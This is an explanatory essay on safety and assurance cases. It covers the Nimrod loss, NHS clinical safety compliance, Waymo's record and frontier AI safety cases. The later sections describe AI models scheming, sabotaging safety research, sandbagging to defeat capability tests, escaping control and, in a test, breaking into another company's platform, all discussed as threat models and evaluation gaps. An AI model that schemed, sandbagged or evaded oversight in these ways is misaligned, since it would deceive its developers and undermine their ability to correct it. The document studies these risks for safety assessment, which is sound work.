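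Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, doubt that calculations of this kind should influence decisions at all. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they place the burden of proof on those who propose a technique. Most of the twelve techniques they reviewed came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two came with any empirical assessment. They then looked for cases that gave implausible answers and found some for nine of the twelve. One technique estimated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that its list of hazards was complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

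Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would never get as far as calculating confidence in that example, because a reviewer would already have rejected an argument with such an inadequate list of hazards. They attach little importance to the absolute values, and use the numbers mainly to compare arguments or find the weakest part of one. They also think that words can be worse than numbers, since American officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they admit that before the Challenger disaster, managers trusted numerical estimates of risk over their engineers' concerns about the seals, and that few practitioners in surveys and interviews are very enthusiastic about numbers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) still called the "calculus of confidence" a research topic.

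The critics have the stronger argument about the final figure. Anyone with the 400 applications can check the interval of 0.58 to 1.11, but an expert's 95% confidence that recruiters read the low-ranked applications can be checked only if the expert has made many similar judgements and someone has recorded how often they were right. Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies, which could show whether cases that score 90% fail less often than cases that score 70%. Until such studies exist, the figures are useful for deciding where to collect more evidence, which for the ranking tool is clearly the comparison of men and women. An employer should be suspicious of a vendor that puts "97% confidence in fairness" on the cover of its assurance case.

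### How a reviewer attacks a case

A reviewer usually goes through the claims, the evidence and the steps between them, asking what could make each one wrong. For the count of past applications, the reviewer might ask who chose the 400, whether the vendor picked the cut-off after seeing the results, and whether the figures include people who withdrew. If the vendor has no answer, the question goes into the case as a defeater. Reviewers don't normally repeat the vendor's work, though one with enough time and authority may commission separate tests.

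Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to look for defeaters too, because developers tend to notice only what supports their own claims. Language models can suggest candidates, and *CoDefeater* examined how well they do this in two case studies. Somebody still has to decide which suggestions matter. A vendor can easily make a list of refuted defeaters long and impressive-looking by filling it with objections that nobody would seriously have made.

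A more thorough approach is to build a counter-case, in which the reviewer makes the best argument against the top claim. Here, the reviewer would argue that version 4.2 treats some applicants unfairly. Among the 400 applications, the tool put twelve fewer women than men in the top group, and the true ratio could be as low as 0.58. The reviewer might add that more women than men take career breaks, that nobody has tested breaks of more than two years, and that recruiters spend only a few seconds on each low-ranked application. If the counter-case is about as convincing as the vendor's case, the vendor's evidence does little to settle whether the tool is fair.

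Some safety engineers build the whole case by starting with the claim "the system is unsafe" and trying to refute every reason for believing it. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed this method, called "eliminative argumentation", from an idea of Francis Bacon's. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the same method within an ordinary case. The method discourages complacency, but developers can refute only the reasons that someone has thought of.

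The reviewer also has to compare the context of the case with how the employer uses the tool, including the version, the kind of vacancy and how far down the list recruiters read. This takes little statistical skill, but a mismatch can invalidate the case, because even a sound argument could be about a tool the employer doesn't use.

### Why machine learning makes completeness hard to argue

Engineers who write a safety case for a railway signal have a specification of what it should do and know what its parts are. They can list how each part could fail and show what happens when it does. They may overlook a failure, but the design gives them reason to think the list is nearly complete.

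Machine learning removes much of that reason. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, drew on 112 earlier studies and concluded that developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. A ranking tool that has learnt to mark down career breaks may also have learnt patterns involving postcodes, hobbies or school names. The vendor can test for any pattern it thinks of, but it has no design document that lists them all, so it has little evidence for its side-claim about completeness.

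Lee and colleagues describe other difficulties that also affect hiring tools. If the vendor builds on another company's language model, that company may change the model without notice, and the old test results may no longer apply. There is also often no correct answer to test against, because nobody knows the right order for 400 applicants. Developers then tend to claim that their system is no worse than what it replaces. The ranking tool would replace the judgment of the employer's recruiters, so the comparison is not very reassuring if they were biased.

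The best-known guide to building safety cases for machine learning is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in an argument template in GSN. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

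Much of the difficulty is in turning an ordinary aim into something a developer can measure. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. This becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. The hiring vendor similarly turns "fairly enough" into a ratio of 0.8. A model can meet the measurable requirement and still fail at the original aim if the requirement represents that aim poorly.

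AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Its argument explicitly assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and the developer has to justify them in that system's safety case. A team could therefore complete all six stages, and repeat some of them as the guidance recommends, without noticing a gap in those requirements. AMLAS was also written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so a tool that kept learning from recruiters' choices would need further arguments.

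Lee and colleagues offer templates for some of the problems that AMLAS leaves open, including comparison with an existing system and frequent updates. They try their approach on a government's AI system for evaluating tenders. A template helps writers remember to state what would make the evidence out of date. But a filled-in template looks complete even if it omits a hazard that neither its designers nor its users thought of.

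Lee and colleagues also recommend conditional claims that state the context and limits of a system. The hiring vendor could replace its claim that the tool ranks applicants fairly with a conditional one. It could say that it tested version 4.2 for differences by sex, ethnicity, age, disability and career breaks, found none above the agreed limits, and will check the results of real vacancies for other differences every three months. Salespeople would probably like this claim less, but the vendor could defend it without showing that it had considered every way the tool could be unfair.

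## Assurance cases in aviation, health care and driverless cars

According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), the nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and British regulators now expect them for new defence, nuclear and rail systems. Engineers in these fields have had decades to learn how a case can fail, and the best-documented failure concerns a British military aircraft.

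### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and met a duct carrying very hot air through the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had created the danger through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

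The Nimrod's safety case, completed eighteen months before the fire, concluded that the aircraft was safe to fly. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official findings quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

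Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated the loss of the Nimrod for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the engineers had already listed the fatal hazard, as number H73. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including H73. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

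The ministry's team then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, Baber, who had led the team, later said it had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have called for further action. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, part of the same duct system had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

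He blamed much of this on a common belief among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That belief gave them little reason to read the reports. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he added that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The customer accepted the case during a PowerPoint session.

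Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices. They described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked compliance with the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen had heard much the same evidence several years earlier at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness complained that auditors "chase paper trails" when they should find out what happens in practice.

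The safety case did not cause the fire, since the duct had been in place for decades, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident. He therefore wanted to keep safety cases but have the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the risks they had to manage rather than assume safety. McDermid and Kelly, two York researchers whose concerns he shared, suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" and stating where more work is needed.

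### Whether arguing for safety makes people less careful

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is flawed. She advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending safety cases for offshore drilling. She read everything she could find on the subject and argued against a safety case regime for the United States in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011).

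Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read doubtful evidence in its favour. An engineer whose job is to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for signs of safety, and can find some in almost any aircraft. A regulator who reads the finished case sees the evidence in the author's order and with the author's interpretation, and may adopt the author's way of thinking when the regulator's job is to challenge it. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways a system could cause harm. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

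Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in the same discussion why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". Many of them work for the manufacturers and so have good reason to see what their employer hopes they will see, yet civil aviation has a good safety record. The comparison shows that a biased position need not ruin an assessment. It doesn't fully answer Leveson, though, because those engineers mostly check designs against detailed rules. Checking whether a wire has the required insulation leaves less room for wishful thinking than judging whether an argument is persuasive.

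Habli and colleagues, who teach and develop safety cases at York, reject some of the criticism as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write the case only after development ends. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. Hawkins, one of the group, later proposed a method meant to reduce it in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), and noted that Leveson's complaints echo Haddon-Cave's. Deliberately searching for defeaters and writing a case for the opposite conclusion are also meant to reduce confirmation bias.

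Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". This claim drew the most attention to her paper, according to Wilkinson in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper for the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The claim is weaker than the argument about bias, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and governments tend to require safety cases where the danger is greatest. A fair test would compare similar rigs under different rules, or the same rigs before and after the rules changed.

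The Nimrod fits Leveson's account in one respect, because those involved expected to find the aircraft safe and did. But QinetiQ also failed to read the reports, and an adviser can just as easily sign a checklist without reading it. Her objection is most serious when the developer writes the case, chooses the reviewer and pays for the review.

### What the NASA-commissioned studies could establish

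NASA paid for two studies of whether assurance cases are worth having. The first (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) described twelve examples from a range of fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating a case. The second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), identified seven claims that supporters make and compared them with case studies and expert interviews.

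Most of the claims came out well, according to the summary by Winstead (2025), in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security*, a set of slides from MITRE:

| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict, as Winstead reports it |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded in history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated |
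| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True, but the rigour can make a case hard to read |
| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely supported, especially for complex or new technology |
| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to show due diligence | Appears well founded |

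These verdicts don't show that assurance cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that the second study rests entirely on existing literature, little of it systematic, and on people's accounts of their own work. Experts who have spent years on assurance cases are likely to value them. The first claim is also hard to disprove, because whenever an assurance case fails, a supporter can say it wasn't suitable there.

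A better study would be expensive. No company will develop the same aircraft twice, once with a safety case and once without, and serious accidents are too rare for a small comparison to reveal much. Companies also seldom publish their cases. Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, tried to break the general claims into smaller, testable ones, such as whether a given form of argument helps a given reader more than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues welcome this but want researchers to explain how a case is supposed to change what engineers do, and to record the type of system and its setting. They also reject the question "do safety cases work?", because a case uses money and attention that could have gone elsewhere and so has to improve safety more than another test programme or stricter rules would.

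Supporters of stricter rules have no proof either. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, say that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite the good record of software in aviation. A regulator choosing between an argument and a checklist therefore relies mostly on judgement. Winstead advises using checklists for familiar technology with a simple design and limited consequences, and requiring an argument for systems that are new, complicated and dangerous. Driverless cars clearly belong in the second group.

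### Two safety cases for every product in English hospitals

In the English National Health Service, software that may affect patients needs two safety cases by law. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies how its product could harm patients, reduces those risks and sets out the evidence in a clinical safety case, which it can reuse for every customer. Under DCB0160, each hospital or other organisation that installs the product has to identify and reduce the risks in its own setting and write its own safety case. A clinician trained in digital safety, known as a clinical safety officer, has to carry out the assessments.

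NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes applies both standards, one to the manufacturer and the other to the hospital. The manufacturer would have to consider that the AI might leave out an allergy, invent a symptom or write down the wrong dose, and might offer tests on recorded consultations as evidence. The hospital would have to consider questions the manufacturer cannot answer for it, including whether doctors with ten minutes per patient read the draft before they approve it, whether the tool copes with local accents and interpreters, and where the text goes in the patient's record. If hiring had the same rules, the vendor of a tool that ranks applicants would write one assurance case, and the employer would write another about how its recruiters use the ranking.

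Nobody monitors compliance centrally. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, measured it using freedom-of-information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied and 178 said how many products they used, 14,747 in total. A product that ten hospitals use counts ten times in that total, because each hospital needs its own case.

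The organisations could give safety details for only some of these products. They held both safety cases for 1,612 of 9,292 products (17.3%) and neither for 5,982 of 8,536 (70.1%). The widely repeated figure of "more than 10,000" products without any safety case comes from applying the 70.1% to all 14,747 products. The typical organisation held both cases for about a quarter of its products, somewhat above the overall rate, because organisations with many products tended to have lower rates. Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 products, reported full compliance, and sixteen reported none.

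The requests were for totals, so the results don't show how many AI note-taking tools have the required cases. These tools are newer than most hospital software, and hospitals may have bought them more carefully than they bought older software, such as a booking system from 2009. Doctors may also have started using some of them without telling anyone. The study can't show which is more common.

Poor record-keeping probably explains part of the gap. One organisation said that suppliers should provide the DCB0129 case "by default" but that nobody records it. Organisations also differed on which products to count. Some hospital trusts reported as few as three, one reported 1,115, and one organisation counted only its five core patient-record systems. *Clinical safety of health IT systems*, the published answer of the Tavistock and Portman, a mental health trust in London, lists five systems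 in use and says that one then being deployed would have both cases. Narrow definitions like these leave out products that ought to have a case, so the true rate may be even lower than 17.3%. Oskrochi and one co-author disclose a commercial interest, as they work for or own firms that sell clinical safety services.

The head of a national council of clinical safety officers called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. Oskrochi and colleagues counted the assurance cases without judging their quality, so even a full set would not have reassured everyone. They know of hospitals that barely adapted a template or copied another hospital's case in full, and they say safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. They also recall an error in a widely used program for estimating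 the risk of heart disease, which went unnoticed for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. A copied case would almost certainly have missed this error, which a good one might have caught.

The ministry had an assurance case for the Nimrod that someone could have read. For most of the NHS products with data, the organisation kept using the product even though it could not produce a case. A legal duty to write an assurance case evidently achieves little if no one asks to see it.

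### UL 4600 and Waymo's published approach

In 2020, the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. TRISMAC's *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a set of conference slides, lists it with two other standards that call for safety cases for cars. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed but misjudge a situation, for example because a camera mistakes a reflection for a pedestrian. UL 4600 requires a single case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance, its data connections and the people who support it remotely.

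UL 4600 contains long lists of things the company must consider, from snow on a sensor to a child behind a parked van. The company may argue each point in its own way, but it must explain anything it leaves out, and an independent assessor has to examine the result. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, but it requires "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds once cars are on the road. If a company claims that its cars keep out of closed lanes, it should count every time a car enters one, even if nobody was hurt.

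Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has published one of the fullest accounts of how a company builds such a case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets the top claim as the "absence of unreasonable risk" and sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards are faults in hardware and software, such as a failed brake sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as failing to yield to cyclists. Operational hazards come from running a service, such as a passenger leaving a door open in traffic. Before a release, Waymo predicts how safely the cars will drive and decides whether that is acceptable. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road.

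The paper explains the method but doesn't include the full evidence or a list of unresolved hazards, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo has an equivalent of H73. They can, however, examine the cars' record on the road.

### What 275 million miles would show

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had exactly that rate, the probability of driving n miles without a death would be

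e^(−n × 1.09/100,000,000).

For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, this probability has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000/1.09 ≈ 275 million miles.

The hiring vendor used the same reasoning for its 300 pairs of CVs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, so a major software change would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

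Waymo has now driven about that far. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The distance does not complete the test for deaths, because Waymo's record includes at least one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the rate of 1.09 counts deaths regardless of fault. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 44% of the time. These numbers are too small to show whether Waymo's cars are much safer than average, slightly safer or no safer when it comes to deaths.

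The evidence on injuries is much stronger because they are far more common. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over the whole distance, and 82% fewer would be about 194. Chance would normally move a count of that size by only about 14 either way, so it cannot explain the difference. The comparison could still be wrong if Waymo, which did the analysis itself, chose a poor comparison group of human drivers. But only a very large error could account for the whole 82% reduction.

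In a safety case, this result would be good evidence for a claim about injuries averaged over several versions of the software, on the kinds of road where the cars did most of their driving. It would be weaker evidence about the latest version. It also provides little evidence about a rare mistake at 65 miles an hour, because the great majority of injury crashes are minor collisions at lower speeds.

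### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

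The 82% figure is based on injury crashes, so these events do not affect it. They still count against the case, because a car that enters a construction site at speed may meet workers on foot, and one that passes a police line may meet whatever the police were keeping traffic away from. Each event is what the previous section called a defeater, here for the claim that the cars handle closed roads safely. Waymo had paused freeway rides before, and when it resumed them it either missed this hazard, underestimated it or judged the risk acceptable.

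California's response also addressed only part of the assurance case, barring the cars from freeways but leaving the city service unchanged. A well-structured case makes such a decision easier because a regulator can see which claims depend on freeway driving.

By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). American law defines vehicle safety in terms of "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and Waymo's top claim uses the same wording. A company that recalls cars for a safety defect can hardly maintain that claim for them until it has repaired them or restricted their use.

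A recall can also be a sign that monitoring works, because someone noticed the problem, the company told the regulator, and the public can look up the date. By contrast, the Nimrod's engineers left their hazard open in a report that the adviser never read. For the recall without a fix, a reviewer would want to know whether the affected cars are still carrying passengers and, if so, what evidence Waymo has that they are safe enough until there is a fix.

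## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier AI models

Waymo can learn from minor collisions before a serious one happens. The developer of a frontier AI model has no comparable record for the harms it worries about most, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or secretly sabotaging the company's safety research. It can't wait for such harms to happen and then estimate their rate, so it has to argue from indirect evidence.

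*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the introduction of safety cases to frontier AI to papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, who pointed to their long use in industries such as nuclear power. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that studies frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published outline cases that developers can adapt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

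Safety cases appeal to governments partly because the developer has to argue that its model is safe. Officials might have to rewrite detailed rules for each generation of frontier models, but they can leave a requirement for a convincing argument unchanged. Someone still has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and few people outside the companies know the models well enough to do so.

### Arguments from inability

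So far, developers have mostly argued that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. They choose the harm, identify the abilities a model would need to cause it, and show that the model fails tasks that require those abilities. If the argument holds, the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the model's aims, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

The vendor of the ranking tool could likewise argue that the tool can't discriminate by age because the employer removes dates of birth before the tool processes an application. The argument fails if the tool can infer an applicant's age from the year she left school. Evidence about what a system can't do is therefore of little use unless the developer has also identified every way the harm could occur.

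Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, as far from able to fully automate research and development. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had "saturated", meaning that models did too well for the tests to show their limits, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. Inability is already hard to argue for cyberattacks, since OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform during a test in July 2026.

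### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. The case's top claim is that the model, when used inside the company, lacks the ability to cause severe harm through "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

In one branch of the argument, DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and the setting it is in) and was as good at stealth as the most skilled humans. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to match those employees. It cites published research and its own threat analysis.

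In the other branch, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. Its evidence is the model's performance on tasks that stand in for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind has released these tasks for others to use.

If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only needs to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 90% confident that it lacks the necessary awareness. If the two judgements could only be wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that the model lacks at least one ability is 99%. If a single error would make both judgements wrong, the chance may be only 90%. "Sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly in tests, could cause such an error.

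The theory about what harm requires has no such backup. A reader who is 80% confident in the theory can be at most 80% confident in the whole argument, however badly the model does in the tests.

### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the case using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped devise. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

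The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case, setting out its structure clearly and listing some of its weaknesses. But they found the top claim hard to assess because the paper doesn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

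They also couldn't tell which system the claim was about. "The model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with memory, tools and other software, which can do much more. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees include the people who maintain Android and Search. An assurance case for the ranking tool would have the same fault if it didn't specify the version and the type of vacancy.

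The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's theory, particularly its premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the cost at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code released by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the usual checks, without any stealth, and reached a system where it could do great damage.

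The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample because a model trying to cause such an outage might only need to get one plausible-looking change approved. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could also reasonably reply that, under its definition, neither event significantly harmed humanity, so the strength of both counterexamples depends on the term that DeepMind left undefined.

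DeepMind gave little evidence for the theory. It cited two works to show that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but the reviewers concluded that they show at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. For the premise about human oversight, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with employees. They thought the analogy was weak because AI systems work faster than employees, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more output than people can read.

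The test results were better evidence, but for a narrower claim. The reviewers judged that they moderately supported the claim that the model did not show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use. Some of the stealth tests overlapped, so they were not all independent evidence, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers gave these verdicts in words because they found numerical likelihoods too subjective. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful but got little direct use from its results, which fits Graydon and Holloway's doubts about calculating confidence.

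The reviewers also objected that DeepMind relied only on testing the product. In aviation or medicine, a company would also have to show that it develops and monitors its products properly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI development and monitoring, but doesn't show that a particular product is safe.

The case may also have been out of date before the review was finished. The review is dated 27 April 2026, about ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below certain alert thresholds, any model developed before the next scheduled test will stay below them too. But the company has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities being tested, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what observation would make the case invalid.

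Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as a research exercise. They judged it as support for a release, which would be too strict a standard for exploratory research. But if it was only research, the public still doesn't know what argument DeepMind relied on for the release.

### The critique from York

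Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticize the whole body of work on frontier safety cases, arguing that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of what engineers do. They do not oppose the method itself, and Habli is one of the York researchers who defended it against Leveson.

The main omission concerns timing. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers mostly treat it as an argument written after training to show that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the ways it could fail, and testing it against bird strikes is one step among many. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include leaving material about dangerous weapons out of the training data, or rejecting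 a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow.

Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in how people apply the method. In one published outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Another proposal is to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, but risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence rejected them. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a careful organisation matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

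They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers had already decided. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in other industries. Researchers who don't adopt the methods behind that record can't rely on it. The studies for NASA showed that the record is less well documented than its admirers suggest, but it is still inconsistent to cite it without adopting the methods.

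Their comparison with aircraft is limited because, as Lee and colleagues found, developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. Some of the safety argument therefore has to be written after training. For example, nobody designed Gemini 2.5 Pro's capacity for stealth the way an engineer designs a fuel duct. But a developer chooses the training data, the safeguards and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could record its reasons when it makes those choices.

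### Whether strong cases will arrive in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will manage to write strong safety cases when they matter most. If a company builds AI better than top human experts within four years, he puts the chance that it will write one below 20%. A strong case, in his sense, would show in a form others could check that the total risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from the company's AI is below something like 0.25%.

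Greenblatt sees two main obstacles: the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable intelligence services, and it would have to rule out scheming. Even if the evidence on scheming were very favourable, he imagines he would still put its probability at about 3%, twelve times his limit, so further safeguards would have to reduce the risk twelvefold. He also doesn't expect a company that failed to make its case to stop, because it would fall behind its competitors. He thinks a relatively careful company probably shouldn't stop alone, since others would carry on.

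Joshua Clymer, whose early paper helped introduce the idea, is more optimistic. He believes companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, and that the main obstacle is that publishing them takes more work than it is worth to the companies. He agrees that they won't be able to give high assurance about vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, but thinks careful developers could become more than 90% confident in its safety. This is closer to Greenblatt's view than it sounds, because 90% confidence leaves a 10% doubt, which is forty times Greenblatt's limit.

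Greenblatt also objects that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue for safety instead of collecting evidence, which is similar to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, which defends the method but doesn't address Greenblatt's forecast.

For the near future, both Greenblatt and Clymer prefer risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found without having to conclude that they are acceptable.

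### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it expected to have under its own safety policy. It also released an internal review of the report and a review by METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models.

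Since version 3 of that policy, Anthropic has committed itself to a risk report every three to six months. A report covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally, whereas DeepMind's case covers one model. In February 2026 Anthropic gave these ratings:

| Risk | What could happen | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
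| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A small group with few resources builds one with AI's help | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Better-resourced attackers create one with AI's help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

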